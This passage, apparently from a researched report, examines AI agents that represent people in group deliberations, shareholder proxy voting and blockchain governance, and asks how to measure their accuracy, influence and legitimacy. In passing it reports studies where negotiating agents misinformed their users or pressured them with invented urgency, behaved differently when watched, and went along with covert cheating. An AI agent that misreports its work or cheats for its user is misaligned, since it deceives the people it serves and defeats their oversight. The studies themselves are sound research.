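Collecting users' own answers would settle most of this. The platform could ask a random sample of users to write two to four sentences on a question before they see what their agent wrote. An average similarity of about 0.74 among the users' answers would mean that the agents had not made the group look more uniform than it was, while an average of 0.60 would mean that they had hidden real disagreement. The researchers could also check whether each agent's opinion was closer to its own user's answer than to those of other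 people in the deliberation. If it was not, the agent would be contributing nothing specific to its user.

### Winning statements that commit to little

The researchers also used the opinions from ten deliberations to compare ten ways of producing a group statement. For each agent, two AI judges decided whether a statement fitted that agent's profile and opinion better than a baseline written by a single model that had read all the opinions. Habermolt's winning statement scored highest with both judges, one preferring it to the baseline in 62% of its clear verdicts and the other in 93%.

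The winning statements were much less useful as policy. The judges rated how ready each was for a policymaker to act on, on a scale where 1 is pure principle, 2 is a general direction with no specifics, and 5 is drafted policy. Habermolt's statements averaged 2.2 and 1.5, while a single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and Duys compare their process to a popularity contest, which favours bland statements that nobody objects to.

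The researchers see a trade-off between representing everyone and making a definite statement, but most of the evidence comes from one judge. In that judge's clear verdicts, the specific statements were more representative than the baseline only 26% of the time, compared with 87% for the other judge. Both judges worked from the agents' profiles and opinions, and no user rated anything. If many agents had defaulted to the same stance, a statement close to that stance would have scored as highly representative.

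### Why so few users correct their agents

Habermolt users can edit or withdraw any opinion, ask their agent to rewrite it, or change the agent's memory, and the platform recalculates the group's result at once. Of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one.

Eight of the 91 users changed their agents' opinions, which is compatible with either very accurate or very poor agents. If all 91 read the opinions carefully, about 91% found nothing worth changing, but if only ten read them, eight of those ten found something to change. Low and Duys lean towards inattention as the explanation. They think hardly anyone checks an agent when the outcome of the deliberation won't change anything, and that getting people to return is at least as hard as representing them accurately. The platform could help distinguish these explanations by recording who opens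 an opinion and what share of those readers leave it unchanged.

Some users also try to correct an agent and then give up. Of the 12 exchanges in which users explained what was wrong, nine ended with a saved revision and three with none. In one of those three, a user objected to an argument for world government by pointing out that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent acknowledged this failure in a new draft but kept the conclusion. The user then left, and the opinion remained unrevised, as it would have if the user had been satisfied.

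Most complaints were about how the agent expressed a user's view, rather than which side it took. Users softened absolute claims, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. They also added positions that the agent had left out, such as a wish for open-source models with a delayed release as well as proprietary ones. One user couldn't understand the opinion at all and asked for simpler language. Habermolt's ban on hedging may well have caused some of the overstatements and omissions, because an agent that isn't allowed to write "however" can't easily express a qualified view. A yes-or-no prediction test would miss such errors. But about half of these complaints followed an email that pointed users to actions the platform considered risky, so they don't show how common each kind of error is.

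Habermolt also sends each user a weekly email about one of their agent's recent actions. To choose it, a model compares the actions the user hasn't reviewed with the agent's stored memory and picks the one most likely to misrepresent the user. This can catch an agent that departs from its memory, but it is less likely to catch a mistake in the memory or a change of mind that was never recorded there. In the housing example, Ruth's agent voted no in April in line with its February entry, so a check against that entry would have found nothing wrong.

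Corrections usually update the agent's memory, which affects what it writes in future, but they don't change what it has already written in other deliberations. If an agent has written 15 opinions and misread its user on something that affects five of them, the user has to find and fix each of the five. The more deliberations an agent joins, the more work it takes the user to fix a mistake.

The platform also can't distinguish a correction of the agent's initial error from a change in the user's mind. The researchers suggest asking the user, with options such as "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind". If the agent misread Ruth from the start, all the past opinions it wrote for her on the subject need correcting, but if she changed her mind in March, those from February were accurate when the agent wrote them.

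### Standing instructions for shareholders

Professional investors also tend to leave defaults alone. In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, a division director at the US Securities and Exchange Commission said that many investment advisers use an outside firm's recommendations as their default votes. Advisers can override them, but the director noted how much effort it takes to override any default.

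Since 2025 the SEC's staff have allowed companies to offer individual shareholders a default way to vote. On 15 September 2025 they sent Exxon Mobil a *no-action letter*, meaning that they would not recommend enforcement if the company did what it had described. Shareholders who enrol give Exxon a standing instruction to vote their shares as its board recommends. According to Sidley (2025), the instruction can cover everything or leave out special situations such as mergers and contested elections of directors. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025) lists the safeguards behind the decision, which include annual reminders and the right to override the instruction before any meeting. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Skadden Discusses SEC Grant of No-Action Relief for Retail Voting Program* notes that the SEC sought views on the idea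 in 2010.

Such a programme could shift results considerably. Individuals own almost 40% of Exxon's shares but voted only a quarter of those at the last annual meeting, according to BCLP (2025). They therefore voted about 10% of all shares and left about 30% unvoted. If the owners of a third of those unvoted shares enrolled, the board would gain about as many automatic votes as individual shareholders now cast.

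These instructions don't use AI, but they are a baseline that an AI delegate would have to beat. Exxon reported that 90% of individual investors had supported the board's recommendations over five years. For a shareholder who agrees with the board nine times out of ten, the standing instruction is right 90% of the time, and it uses no information about that person. The Stanford students' agents matched 62% of their votes, though on a different and probably more contested set of proposals. But the standing instruction's errors all favour the board, so they won't cancel out.

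In September 2026 the SEC staff went further and approved a similar plan in *The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc* (2026), on condition that shareholders still receive the full proxy materials and can opt out or override their instructions at no cost. Goldman must also remind them each year that they are enrolled, which instructions they chose and how to change them. Because it plans to invite its own employees too, Goldman promised that enrolling would not affect their pay or promotion. The staff sent a letter to Tesla a day later, and any company that runs its programme in the same way can rely on that letter, according to Hunter's *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (2026).

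James McRitchie, an activist investor whom Hunter quotes, called the approved design "blatantly one-sided" and wanted shareholders to be able to set instructions based on their own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on executive pay. On 8 October the SEC's staff responded that companies needn't offer any alternative to following the board, but that a programme could, with certain caveats, let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations. That would widen the choice, but a third party gives all its followers the same recommendation, whereas a personal agent would work out a vote for each shareholder. Companies made little use of these programmes in the 2026 voting season.

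Vanguard lets fund investors choose among ready-made voting policies. Vanguard (2026) reports that over half a million investors took part this year, a more than sixfold increase. A policy reflects more of an investor's values than an instruction to follow the board does, but it applies the same principles for everyone who picks it.

On 2 December the SEC itself, rather than its staff, published the *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, new guidance for advisers who vote on clients' behalf. It confirms that an adviser and a client with a passive strategy, such as tracking an index, can agree that the adviser won't vote or will only abstain. According to *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026), the guidance also accepts mirror voting, in which the adviser follows the result among other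 shareholders, and pass-through voting, in which the fund's investors decide for themselves.

Pass-through voting could create demand for personal agents, because an index fund investor holds small stakes in hundreds of companies and can't study every motion. Fulay and colleagues designed their AI representatives for this purpose. But permission to pass votes through to investors doesn't settle what counts as a valid instruction from an investor's software.

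### AI advice for fund managers

Some professional investors already use AI to help decide their votes. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management business, which manages more than $7 trillion, stopped using the advisory firms ISS and Glass Lewis. Fortune (2026) reported that the business would rely solely on an internal, AI-driven voting platform called Proxy IQ.

The company memo behind the news describes JPMorgan's AI as advising on votes rather than deciding them. Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* quotes *The Wall Street Journal*'s account of the memo, in which JPMorgan uses its Proxy IQ platform to manage votes at US companies, and the AI analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. The Daily Upside likewise describes the managers as using the system's data to guide their votes. ESG Today's *JPMorgan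 Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* reports that Proxy IQ covers every aspect of the US voting process, which is consistent with an advisory role if the managers still make the final choice. These accounts all draw on the same internal memo, and they don't show how often managers reject a recommendation.

Proxy IQ is therefore an adviser to an institution rather than a representative agent like Ruth's. The fund managers owe their clients good judgment, as trustees do, and nothing in the reports suggests that the system builds a profile of any client's opinions. If it gives poor advice, the harm is the same for all the clients on whose behalf the manager votes, whatever they think about climate policy or executive pay.

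The SEC director also promoted AI in the speech, inviting advisers to imagine an agent that checks hundreds of company documents against their "expressed values" and recommends how to vote at almost no cost. The director added that people would need to train such agents and review their output. The director was speaking personally, so the speech has no legal force.

The December guidance requires advisers who accept voting authority to investigate enough to avoid basing their votes on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. The day after it was published, SEC chair Paul Atkins said that advisers remain responsible for their votes even when they use an advisory firm, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). An adviser who replaces that firm with an AI system would presumably remain responsible too.

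### AI delegates in blockchain organisations

Some blockchain projects, known as *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), let holders of a digital token vote on matters such as how to spend shared funds. DAOs seem well suited to AI delegates because members vote electronically, turnout is often low and many members already delegate their votes.

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal agents that learn from a user's past actions and vote in DAOs on the user's behalf. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* summarises the plan and argues against it. BeTrueCore agrees that low turnout and the power of large token holders are problems, but wants people to vote for themselves under cryptographic protection, so that nobody can watch them vote and pressure them.

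The lottery experiment gives some support for learning from past actions. But the members who most need an agent seldom vote, so they have the shortest voting records. An agent would have to infer their opinions from other activity, such as what they buy and sell.

House of Stake, the governing body of another blockchain, NEAR, has announced a partnership with Stanford OpenLab to study AI agents in governance, with human oversight. The partners plan to propose prototypes to the community for evaluation. Members of House of Stake can vote directly or appoint a delegate, and the delegates listed in its documentation are experienced individuals and teams, such as the company Aurora Labs. AI delegates at NEAR therefore appear to be at the research stage, with no sign that any of them casts binding votes.

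It would be hard to rule this out completely for any DAO, because a public blockchain shows how an account voted but not whether a person or a program made the decision. A human delegate could also follow an AI system's advice every time without telling anyone.

### What operators could measure

None of these operators appears to publish how often its system takes the position that the people it represents would have taken. Habermolt has released by far the most detail, including its prompts, but no such figure. The comparison behind such a figure would also have to differ from system to system, because the systems work out their positions in different ways.

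| System | What determines the position | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Exxon's standing instruction | The board's recommendation | Votes that enrolled shareholders would cast themselves |
| Vanguard's voting choice | A policy the investor picked | Votes the same investor would cast on individual proposals |
| Proxy IQ | A portfolio manager with AI advice | Clients' financial returns, or their stated wishes |
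| Habermolt | An agent's reading of one person's profile | The user's own answer, written before seeing the agent's |

The companies with standing instructions will at least be able to count how often shareholders override those instructions. That count will have the same flaw as Habermolt's revision figures, because it won't distinguish a shareholder who never opens the annual reminder from one who agrees with the board. A company could better estimate how many participants agree by asking a few hundred of them, chosen at random, how they would vote on next year's proposals before telling them the board's recommendations.

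## What represented people report, and whose agent has more influence

Researchers can ask people how well an agent represented them instead of guessing what a user's silence means. Anthis and colleagues did this in a preregistered study with 746 Americans, published in November 2026.

Each participant helped divide an imaginary budget among four priorities using three processes in random order, each on a different AI-related topic, such as education or privacy. In *direct discussion*, they exchanged short messages with four AI agents that played other people. In *representation*, an agent asked them three questions about the topic and then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents, which the participant could follow. In both processes, a separate model called the Policy Writer drafted the budget and revised it after each round. In the third process, a single AI interviewed the participant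 and then wrote the budget alone.

At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with each process from 1 to 10. Direct discussion averaged 7.6, representation 6.9 and the single AI 6.1.

The study's best-known result is that representation closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure comes from a different set of ratings. After each process, participants said how far they agreed with statements such as that they would recommend it to a friend or that it was pleasant to use. The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Representation scored 0.26 above the single AI, and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it:

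$$\frac{0.26}{0.38} \approx 68\%$$

The share is smaller on the 1-to-10 ratings, where representation gained 0.8 of the 1.5 points, or about 53%. It is 40% (0.08 out of 0.20) on the ratings participants gave while each process was still running. Representation came second on all three measures, so its rank doesn't depend on which one is used, but 68% is the highest of the three shares.

On perceived fairness, representation closed 82% of the gap with direct discussion, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Participants were asked, for example, whether the process had been free of bias and whether they had influenced the outcome. They had little basis for judging bias, because each saw only one such discussion.

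Direct discussion was also an unusual comparison, because each participant was the only human among bots. One participant found it hard to keep up with them. When participants compared being represented with an imagined discussion among humans, their opinions split evenly.

### Why a satisfied user may still be misrepresented

Participants generally said that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. But some complained about losing control, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled."

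Participants randomly assigned a less cooperative agent, which pushed harder for their priorities, liked representation more, relative to direct discussion, than the average participant did. Satisfaction with every process was also higher among people who already used AI a lot or who tended to give answers that made them look good. A company that compared satisfaction scores could therefore conclude that its agents represented heavy AI users better, when those users gave every process higher scores.

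Participants preferred speaking directly, and the gap in satisfaction stayed almost the same when the researchers controlled for how accurate people thought their agents had been. This is most likely because many people value speaking for themselves, however well someone else would do it. Alternatively, the accuracy ratings may have been too crude to explain much, since participants gave them only once, after all three processes.

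Participants' preferred budgets also changed between the start and end of each process, by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent represented them and 15.4 when they took part themselves. An agent that argued perfectly for its user's opening budget would therefore have been an average of 13.9 points away from the budget the user preferred at the end. Some of this change is probably ordinary inconsistency, but we can't tell how much because the study had no group that simply answered twice.

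A person who calls the agent accurate at the end may be comparing its words with their original view, a vague memory of the interview, or a new view that the agent helped form. Measuring accuracy would require the agent to fill in the same budget form as its user before the discussion, without seeing the user's answers.

People may also feel represented by a text that their agent had no part in. In a trial with invented personas played by a model, Anthis and colleagues had groups of agents write policies for AI systems that work in swarms. The personas rated how well each policy represented their perspective from 1 to 5. They gave their own group's policy an average of 4.65 and gave 3.97 to a policy from a group in which no agent had represented them. Most of the policies contained similar, widely acceptable rules, such as requiring human approval for certain actions. Real people might give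 lower ratings than these personas did, but a high rating for a popular policy would still be weak evidence that any one person's agent had represented them well.

These participants also saw more of their agents' work than most users will, because they were taking part in a study and could follow a short discussion. The low correction rate on *Habermolt* suggests that few users check. In the morning, Ruth would probably read her agent's summary of a meeting, so her rating of the agent would depend partly on how it described its own work. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust such summaries. It reports on 11,200 simulated negotiations using eight models. In some of them, another model played a user who could talk to the agent but couldn't see the negotiation. In 14.3% of the games with a user, the agent misinformed that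 user or pressured them with invented urgency. For example, one agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. These negotiations were about prices and shares of goods, and an AI judge identified the misconduct, so the rate may differ for summaries of meetings.

### When a weaker agent gets a worse deal

People may also fail to notice that an agent served them badly, even when it understood what they wanted. The best evidence comes from buying and selling, where researchers can compare prices. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees traded belongings through AI agents. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then haggled with one another for a week without consulting the employees.

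Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and participants exchanged real goods based on the results of one of them. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants didn't know about this difference when they answered the survey.

People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

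Participants' fairness ratings showed no sign of this. On the seven-point scale, 4 meant a balanced deal, and scores towards either end meant the deal was unfair to one side. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. However, an average near 4 can also occur when high and low scores cancel out.

The participants also ranked the sets of deals their agents had made in the four versions. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. If people had no preference between the two, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, which is plausible, but 28 people are too few to show it. If 61% of people really preferred their Opus result, as in this sample, a study would need about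 170 people for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Some participants may also have noticed the difference but cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The purchase would have passed a test of how well the agent had learned his taste.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already found that weaker models got worse prices in simulated sales of cars, electronics and property. The models they tested are now long out of date, and the experiment involved no human users, so it can't show whether anyone would have noticed the worse prices.

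A separate bargaining experiment suggests that people don't necessarily prefer the arrangement that earns them most. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. In one game an AI could advise them, in another it could comment on their plans, and in a third it could act for them without their approval. Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the adviser if they played again, and 19% the delegate. Yet only groups with access to the delegate earned more than earlier groups without AI, by about 8% of the maximum possible gain. The evidence for that increase is weak, because it wasn't statistically significant after correction for three comparisons.

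All of these studies concern bargaining rather than group votes. A seller can find out what similar bikes sell for, but Ruth has no similar way to find out how much a better agent would have changed her building's decision. Even the participants in Project Deal could compare results only because Anthropic ran the market four times. *Training AI to Govern for Us* conjectures that unnoticed disadvantages will be larger in politics than in trade. That may be right, but none of these experiments tests it.

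### Measuring an agent's influence

In a second experiment, Anthis and colleagues measured influence directly by running 5,947 budget discussions, each among five agents representing invented personas. They randomly varied the instructions that each persona gave its agent, including how long its messages should be, how cooperative it should be and whether it should demand exact percentages. They also randomized the speaking order and each agent's model.

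They measured influence by how similar the final budget was to the one the persona had wanted before the discussion. If $b_i$ is the percentage that the persona wanted for priority $i$, and $g_i$ is the percentage in the group's final budget, the score is

$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4} |b_i - g_i|$$

Suppose that Ruth wants to spend an education budget as follows, but the group divides the money equally.

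| Priority | Ruth's budget | Group's budget | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping students safe from harmful AI | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Lessons on how AI works | 30% | 25% | 5 |
| AI tools for all students | 20% | 25% | 5 |
| Learning without AI | 10% | 25% | 15 |

The differences add up to 40, and half of that is 20, so the similarity is 80. The group would have to move 20% of the money to match Ruth's budget. The formula halves the total because each percentage point moved from one priority to another would otherwise count twice.

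A persona can get a high score, such as 80, without any influence if its preferences are close to everyone else's. To establish a baseline, the researchers repeated the experiment with 6,000 discussions in which all the agents ran on Google's Gemini models. For the same topic, final budgets averaged 75.0 for similarity to a persona's own budget when the persona had an agent in the group, and 68.8 when it did not. Having one of the five agents in the discussion therefore raised the score by about 6.2 points.

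The table shows how much each factor changed the score in the Gemini experiment.

| Change | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | 0.36 |
| One step less cooperative on a ten-point scale | 0.34 |
| Demanding the persona's exact percentages | 2.45 |
| Demanding exaggerated percentages | 2.12 |
| Speaking fifth in each round instead of first | 1.75 |
| Using the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.28 |

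The same factors had significant effects in the main experiment, which used models from five companies. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the other four models, and Mistral Large had less. Telling an agent to argue analytically rather than emotionally made no significant difference in either experiment.

Exaggerated demands worked less well than demands for the true percentages in the main experiment, and about equally well in the Gemini experiment. One possible reason is that the agents with exaggerated demands were told to wait for the first draft before making them, while the others could state their figures from the start.

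### Unequal weight for equally accurate agents

The score reflects both how accurately an agent represents its user and how much it influences the group. An agent given exact percentages knows more about what its user wants, so part of its higher score probably comes from better information. An uncooperative agent may score higher because it persuades the group or because its position drifts less. Message length and speaking order are better evidence of unequal influence, since neither gives the agent more information about its user.

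Suppose that Ruth and her neighbour both have agents that understand them perfectly. Ruth's agent speaks first, writes about 20 words at a time and has a cooperativeness of 8. Her neighbour's agent speaks fifth, writes about 80 words and has a cooperativeness of 3. If the effects in the Gemini experiment simply add up, the neighbour's agent gains

$$6 \times 0.36 + 5 \times 0.34 + 1.75 \approx 5.6 \text{ points}$$

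over Ruth's. That is nearly as much as the 6.2 points that a persona gained, on average, from having an agent in the discussion at all. The experiment doesn't establish that the effects add up in this way, but it shows that a group can treat every agent's opinion as accurate and still give some users more weight. The theoretical model of disclosure by Chen, Huang and Luo reaches a similar conclusion by another route, since people near the default stance do well in it.

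Users also have a reason to make their agents more aggressive. In these experiments, people with less cooperative agents liked representation more, and simulated users with such agents got more of what they wanted. If everyone made their agents more aggressive, the advantage would presumably shrink, and discussions would be longer and less friendly. Anthis and colleagues raise the related concern that people could deliberately manipulate the process this way, and 80% of their participants were at least moderately worried about that.

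Aggressive instructions don't always work, though. In Project Deal, they had no significant effect on whether an item sold or on either side's prices, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. A buyer can leave a pushy seller for another one, while the Policy Writer had instructions to reflect what all the agents said.

The best speaking position also depends on the process. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model debate multiple-choice questions in turn, then decide by majority vote. When the two sides initially disagreed and the group settled on one side's answer, it chose the stronger model's answer 80% of the time if that model spoke first and 59% if it spoke last. Anthis and colleagues found the opposite, but their Policy Writer revised the draft right after the last agent spoke,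 which may have favoured late speakers. In the debates, the first speaker's answer could sway the other agents before they gave their own.

The two experiments had consistent results on cooperation. When Xu and colleagues made the stronger model less agreeable, it prevailed in more disagreements and the group answered slightly more questions correctly. The stronger model's extra influence helped because it was right more often. But Ruth's preferences for her building are no more or less correct than her neighbour's, so having a better model doesn't entitle either of them to more influence.

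### The cost of being labelled an AI

When people and agents decide together, an agent may also lose influence simply because people know it is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played a game in groups of three. In each round, the players had to agree on how to split 12 points, and any two could make a deal that left out the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was a person.

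In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less than players with the human label. Other players left them out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from smaller shares in the deals that included them. They got less even when all three players agreed to a split.

The penalty was about the same when groups were told that the AI players were acting on behalf of humans, although the study can't rule out a small difference. The gap was larger when two of the three players were labeled human than when only one was. If most owners attend Ruth's meeting in person and she sends an agent, she may face the larger gap.

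In a vote, unlike in this game, every ballot counts equally whatever its label. The penalty is more likely to matter before the vote, when the owners negotiate over what the motion should say. Hiding the label might remove the penalty, but then the neighbours wouldn't know whether they were negotiating with Ruth or with software.

### Would speaking limits help?

Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a speaking budget, such as ten contributions to use at any time. They note that nobody has yet tested how such budgets affect representation.

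Their own results give reason to doubt that limiting the number of messages would be enough. Every agent in the experiment already sent one message per round, and influence still varied with message length, speaking order, tone and model. A limit on total words would address length more directly. Letting agents choose when to speak could even help those whose models are better at timing. A group could instead randomize the speaking order each round, which would spread any advantage of position even if no one knows which position is best.

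Giving every agent the same word limit would also leave out more of some users' positions than of others'. Ruth's view of the heat pump depends on the noise, the payment date and where the pump would stand, while a neighbour who just wants the cheapest option can say so in five words. One compromise would be to let every agent submit a written statement of its user's conditions and to limit only the discussion that follows.

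Groups could avoid the problem by collecting each agent's preferred budget on a form and averaging the budgets, though this would remove the influence of good arguments as well as long messages.

Researchers could test these options by running the same discussions under different rules. In each run, two agents would have identical profiles but differ in message length, tone or model. The researchers would measure the gap in influence between the two agents under each rule, and whether the final budgets still reflected the reasons users had given. They would also need to repeat the test with all the agents instructed to seek as much influence as possible, because a limit that works among polite agents may fail once users learn to get around it.

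## Arguments over whether an agent's vote should count as its user's

People would still disagree about whether agents' votes were their users' own even if every agent had equal influence and understood its user perfectly. Accuracy data can't settle this, because the dispute is about what gives anyone the right to act for someone else. For example, a good pollster might predict all 120 votes in Ruth's building, but the owners wouldn't let the pollster cast them.

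### The case for sending an agent

Supporters of delegation compare agents with the representation people have now, which is often poor. An essay in AI Frontiers, taken from Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes how little voters can tell their politicians. They choose a candidate every few years, and the winner has to guess most of what they want from polls, social media and a few conversations. Ballot measures let voters answer a specific question, but only with a yes or no to a fixed text, so a popular idea can fail because of a small flaw in its wording and then wait years for another vote. Agents could respond to many versions of a proposal at any time of year.

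Many people also take no part. AI tools can now summarise thousands of contributions, but Low and Duys point out that this only modestly widens the group who contribute. AI Frontiers notes that turnout is often lower among poorer people, and argues that equal access to agents could give them a more equal say.

A politician represents a whole district, including people who voted for someone else, whereas an agent can serve one person. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish representatives, such as lawyers, who act for one side, from go-betweens, such as matchmakers, who deal with both. They expect most agents to be go-betweens that serve the technology companies running them. The "agent advocates" they propose would act only for the user, and could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. They discuss shopping, services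 and online content rather than voting, but the same conflict of interest could arise if Meta's Muse advised its users on a ballot measure to tax technology companies.

In César Hidalgo's augmented democracy, digital twins supply opinions that people haven't stated. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on this idea, compares its method to earlier urban planning research in which people chose between pairs of streetscapes. Researchers trained models on those choices and used them to produce detailed maps of how people would rate whole cities. The thesis applies the same approach to policy proposals. The method can infer a lot from a few answers per person, but a vote, unlike a map of attractive streets, can oblige people to pay for something.

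### Authorisation and the power to dismiss

One of the four views of representation that the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished concerns the arrangements that make someone a representative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, this view has two dimensions, authorisation and accountability. Montanaro (2008), in *Self-Authorized Representatives*, notes that people usually take democratic representation to involve both. For example, voters authorise senators by electing them and hold them to account at the next election. An agent could predict all of its user's opinions even if the user had not authorised it and could not hold it to account.

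When researchers build a twin from someone's survey answers, that person didn't appoint it and can't dismiss it. Jarrett and colleagues, who meant their agents only for simulation, note that the agents were trained to mimic people, including their biases, and not to be factual or transparent. They add that if someone used such simulations to improve a real process, real people would have to evaluate the result. Luo, Arora and Guirado also call for safeguards in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026). eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* argues that legitimacy often depends on giving a voice to the people a decision affects most, and that a statistically accurate model doesn't do this.

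These objections have less force against an agent that Ruth set up herself. She appointed it and can switch it off at any time, while voters may have to wait years to remove a senator. But she appointed it to do her shopping, and later sent it to a meeting with instructions about the roof and the monthly charge. She probably did not authorise it to take a position on a heat pump. A written mandate could largely solve this problem by naming the group, the kinds of decision the agent may make and a spending limit.

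Accountability is harder to achieve. The wish to keep their seats gives senators a reason to listen to voters, but software loses nothing when its user deletes it. Defenders of delegation can reply that punishment is only a means to better representation, which users can get directly by replacing a bad agent. Replacement works only if the user notices the bad votes, and few Habermolt users have ever corrected an opinion. Helping to build the agent may not make people more watchful, since the subtitle of *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* is "participation may drive overtrust". A replacement that runs on the same model might also repeat the mistake.

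Counting an agent's vote as its user's also affects the other voters. Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that people accept losing a majority vote partly because they can see how the procedure works. They find it hard to see why the losers should accept a decision made through AI agents. A simple count, with one ballot per person and a total that anyone can check, could answer part of this objection, but the losers could still doubt whether the ballots reflect voters' views. When the boiler motion passed by 80 to 40, 50 of the winning votes came from the model's default stance, and an owner who lost could fairly say that no majority had wanted a new system. That complaint would be much weaker if those 50 owners had confirmed their votes.

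Seth Lazar co-wrote both this critique and the proposal for agent advocates. The two positions are compatible because an agent that buys a bicycle decides only for its user, while an agent that votes helps impose a decision on other people.

### What people miss when an agent goes instead

Another objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate agent that its user had properly authorised. Deliberation is supposed to change the people who take part, but Lazar and Manuali argue that systems that train models to represent people treat opinions as fixed. Designers could correct this by asking users again. Lazar and Manuali also object that users of these systems no longer have to meet people who disagree with them, see the matter from the other side and perhaps give ground. They consider that exchange valuable in itself, so in their view a better agent can't make up for its loss.

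AI Frontiers makes the case for delegation but raises a similar concern. People form political opinions through education, discussion and debate, and they lose that process if they let agents argue for them and only hear the result. They could also come to believe the agent's version of their preferences and lose any conviction of their own.

The researchers acknowledge that on *Habermolt*, agents do most of the changing of minds in place of their users. Users may still learn something from reading the winning statement, but the platform can't separate its effect on their later opinions from the effects of other reading or the passage of time. The agents are also poor stand-ins for people who change their minds through discussion, since Jang and colleagues found that much of the change in the agents' positions occurs without their hearing one another.

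The best reply is that most of these users wouldn't have come to the meeting anyway. Lazar and Manuali themselves think that people's unwillingness to spend time deliberating is a bigger obstacle than any shortage of moderators. If 30 of the 120 owners attend meetings and the other 90 start sending agents, the 30 can still talk to one another as before. But if 20 of the 30 then send agents too, only ten people remain to persuade one another. None of the experiments described here measured how often agents replace people who would otherwise have attended.

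*AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on deliberation and on choosing citizens by lot, and should look instead at lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. From that perspective, whether Ruth attends a particular meeting may matter less than whether she and her neighbours remain a group that can act together, for instance by challenging the company that manages the building.

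Lazar and Manuali also doubt that agents would preserve the benefits of collective judgment. The *Condorcet jury theorem* shows why many independent opinions can be better than one. If $n$ people (an odd number) each have a probability $p$ of being right, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If 101 agents all adopt the judgment of one model that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time. This argument applies mainly to trustees, because accurate delegates would reproduce their users' separate judgments. It also applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a roof will last another winter.

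### Whether people act less responsibly through a machine

Lavi favours giving every citizen an agent but worries that people will be capricious if they only have to state an opinion and have no responsibility for carrying it out. Lavi proposes protecting basic principles with separate rules that are harder to change, as constitutions do.

Experiments on delegation have mixed results. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) review several of them in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*. In bargaining games, people acted more fairly through an agent they had programmed than they did in person. In *collective risk* games, where a group has to reach a shared target or its members risk a loss, groups succeeded significantly more often when their members chose or programmed agents to play for them. One explanation is that an agent commits people to a plan, so they can't abandon it in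 anger at another player's move. However, some players ended up with much more than others, and most said they would rather play the game themselves. People in the budget study similarly preferred to speak directly.

Other experiments in the review found that delegation made dishonesty more likely. People preferred their agents to cheat covertly when the agents' design left the cheating implicit. Language-model agents tend to go along with dishonest requests, which Han and colleagues attribute to developers designing them to please users.

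The way people give instructions might explain part of the difference. Someone who sets a goal such as "get me the best result" can avoid thinking about how the agent will achieve it, which is harder to do when writing an explicit instruction such as "keep most of the money". If Ruth tells her agent to keep her costs down, it might vote to make the top-floor owners pay for the whole roof, which she might be ashamed to propose in front of them. These experiments used games rather than votes, so the size of any such effect on voting is unknown.

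### Four kinds of mandate

How much these objections matter depends on what the user has allowed the agent to do.

| Mandate | What the user still does | Main objections |
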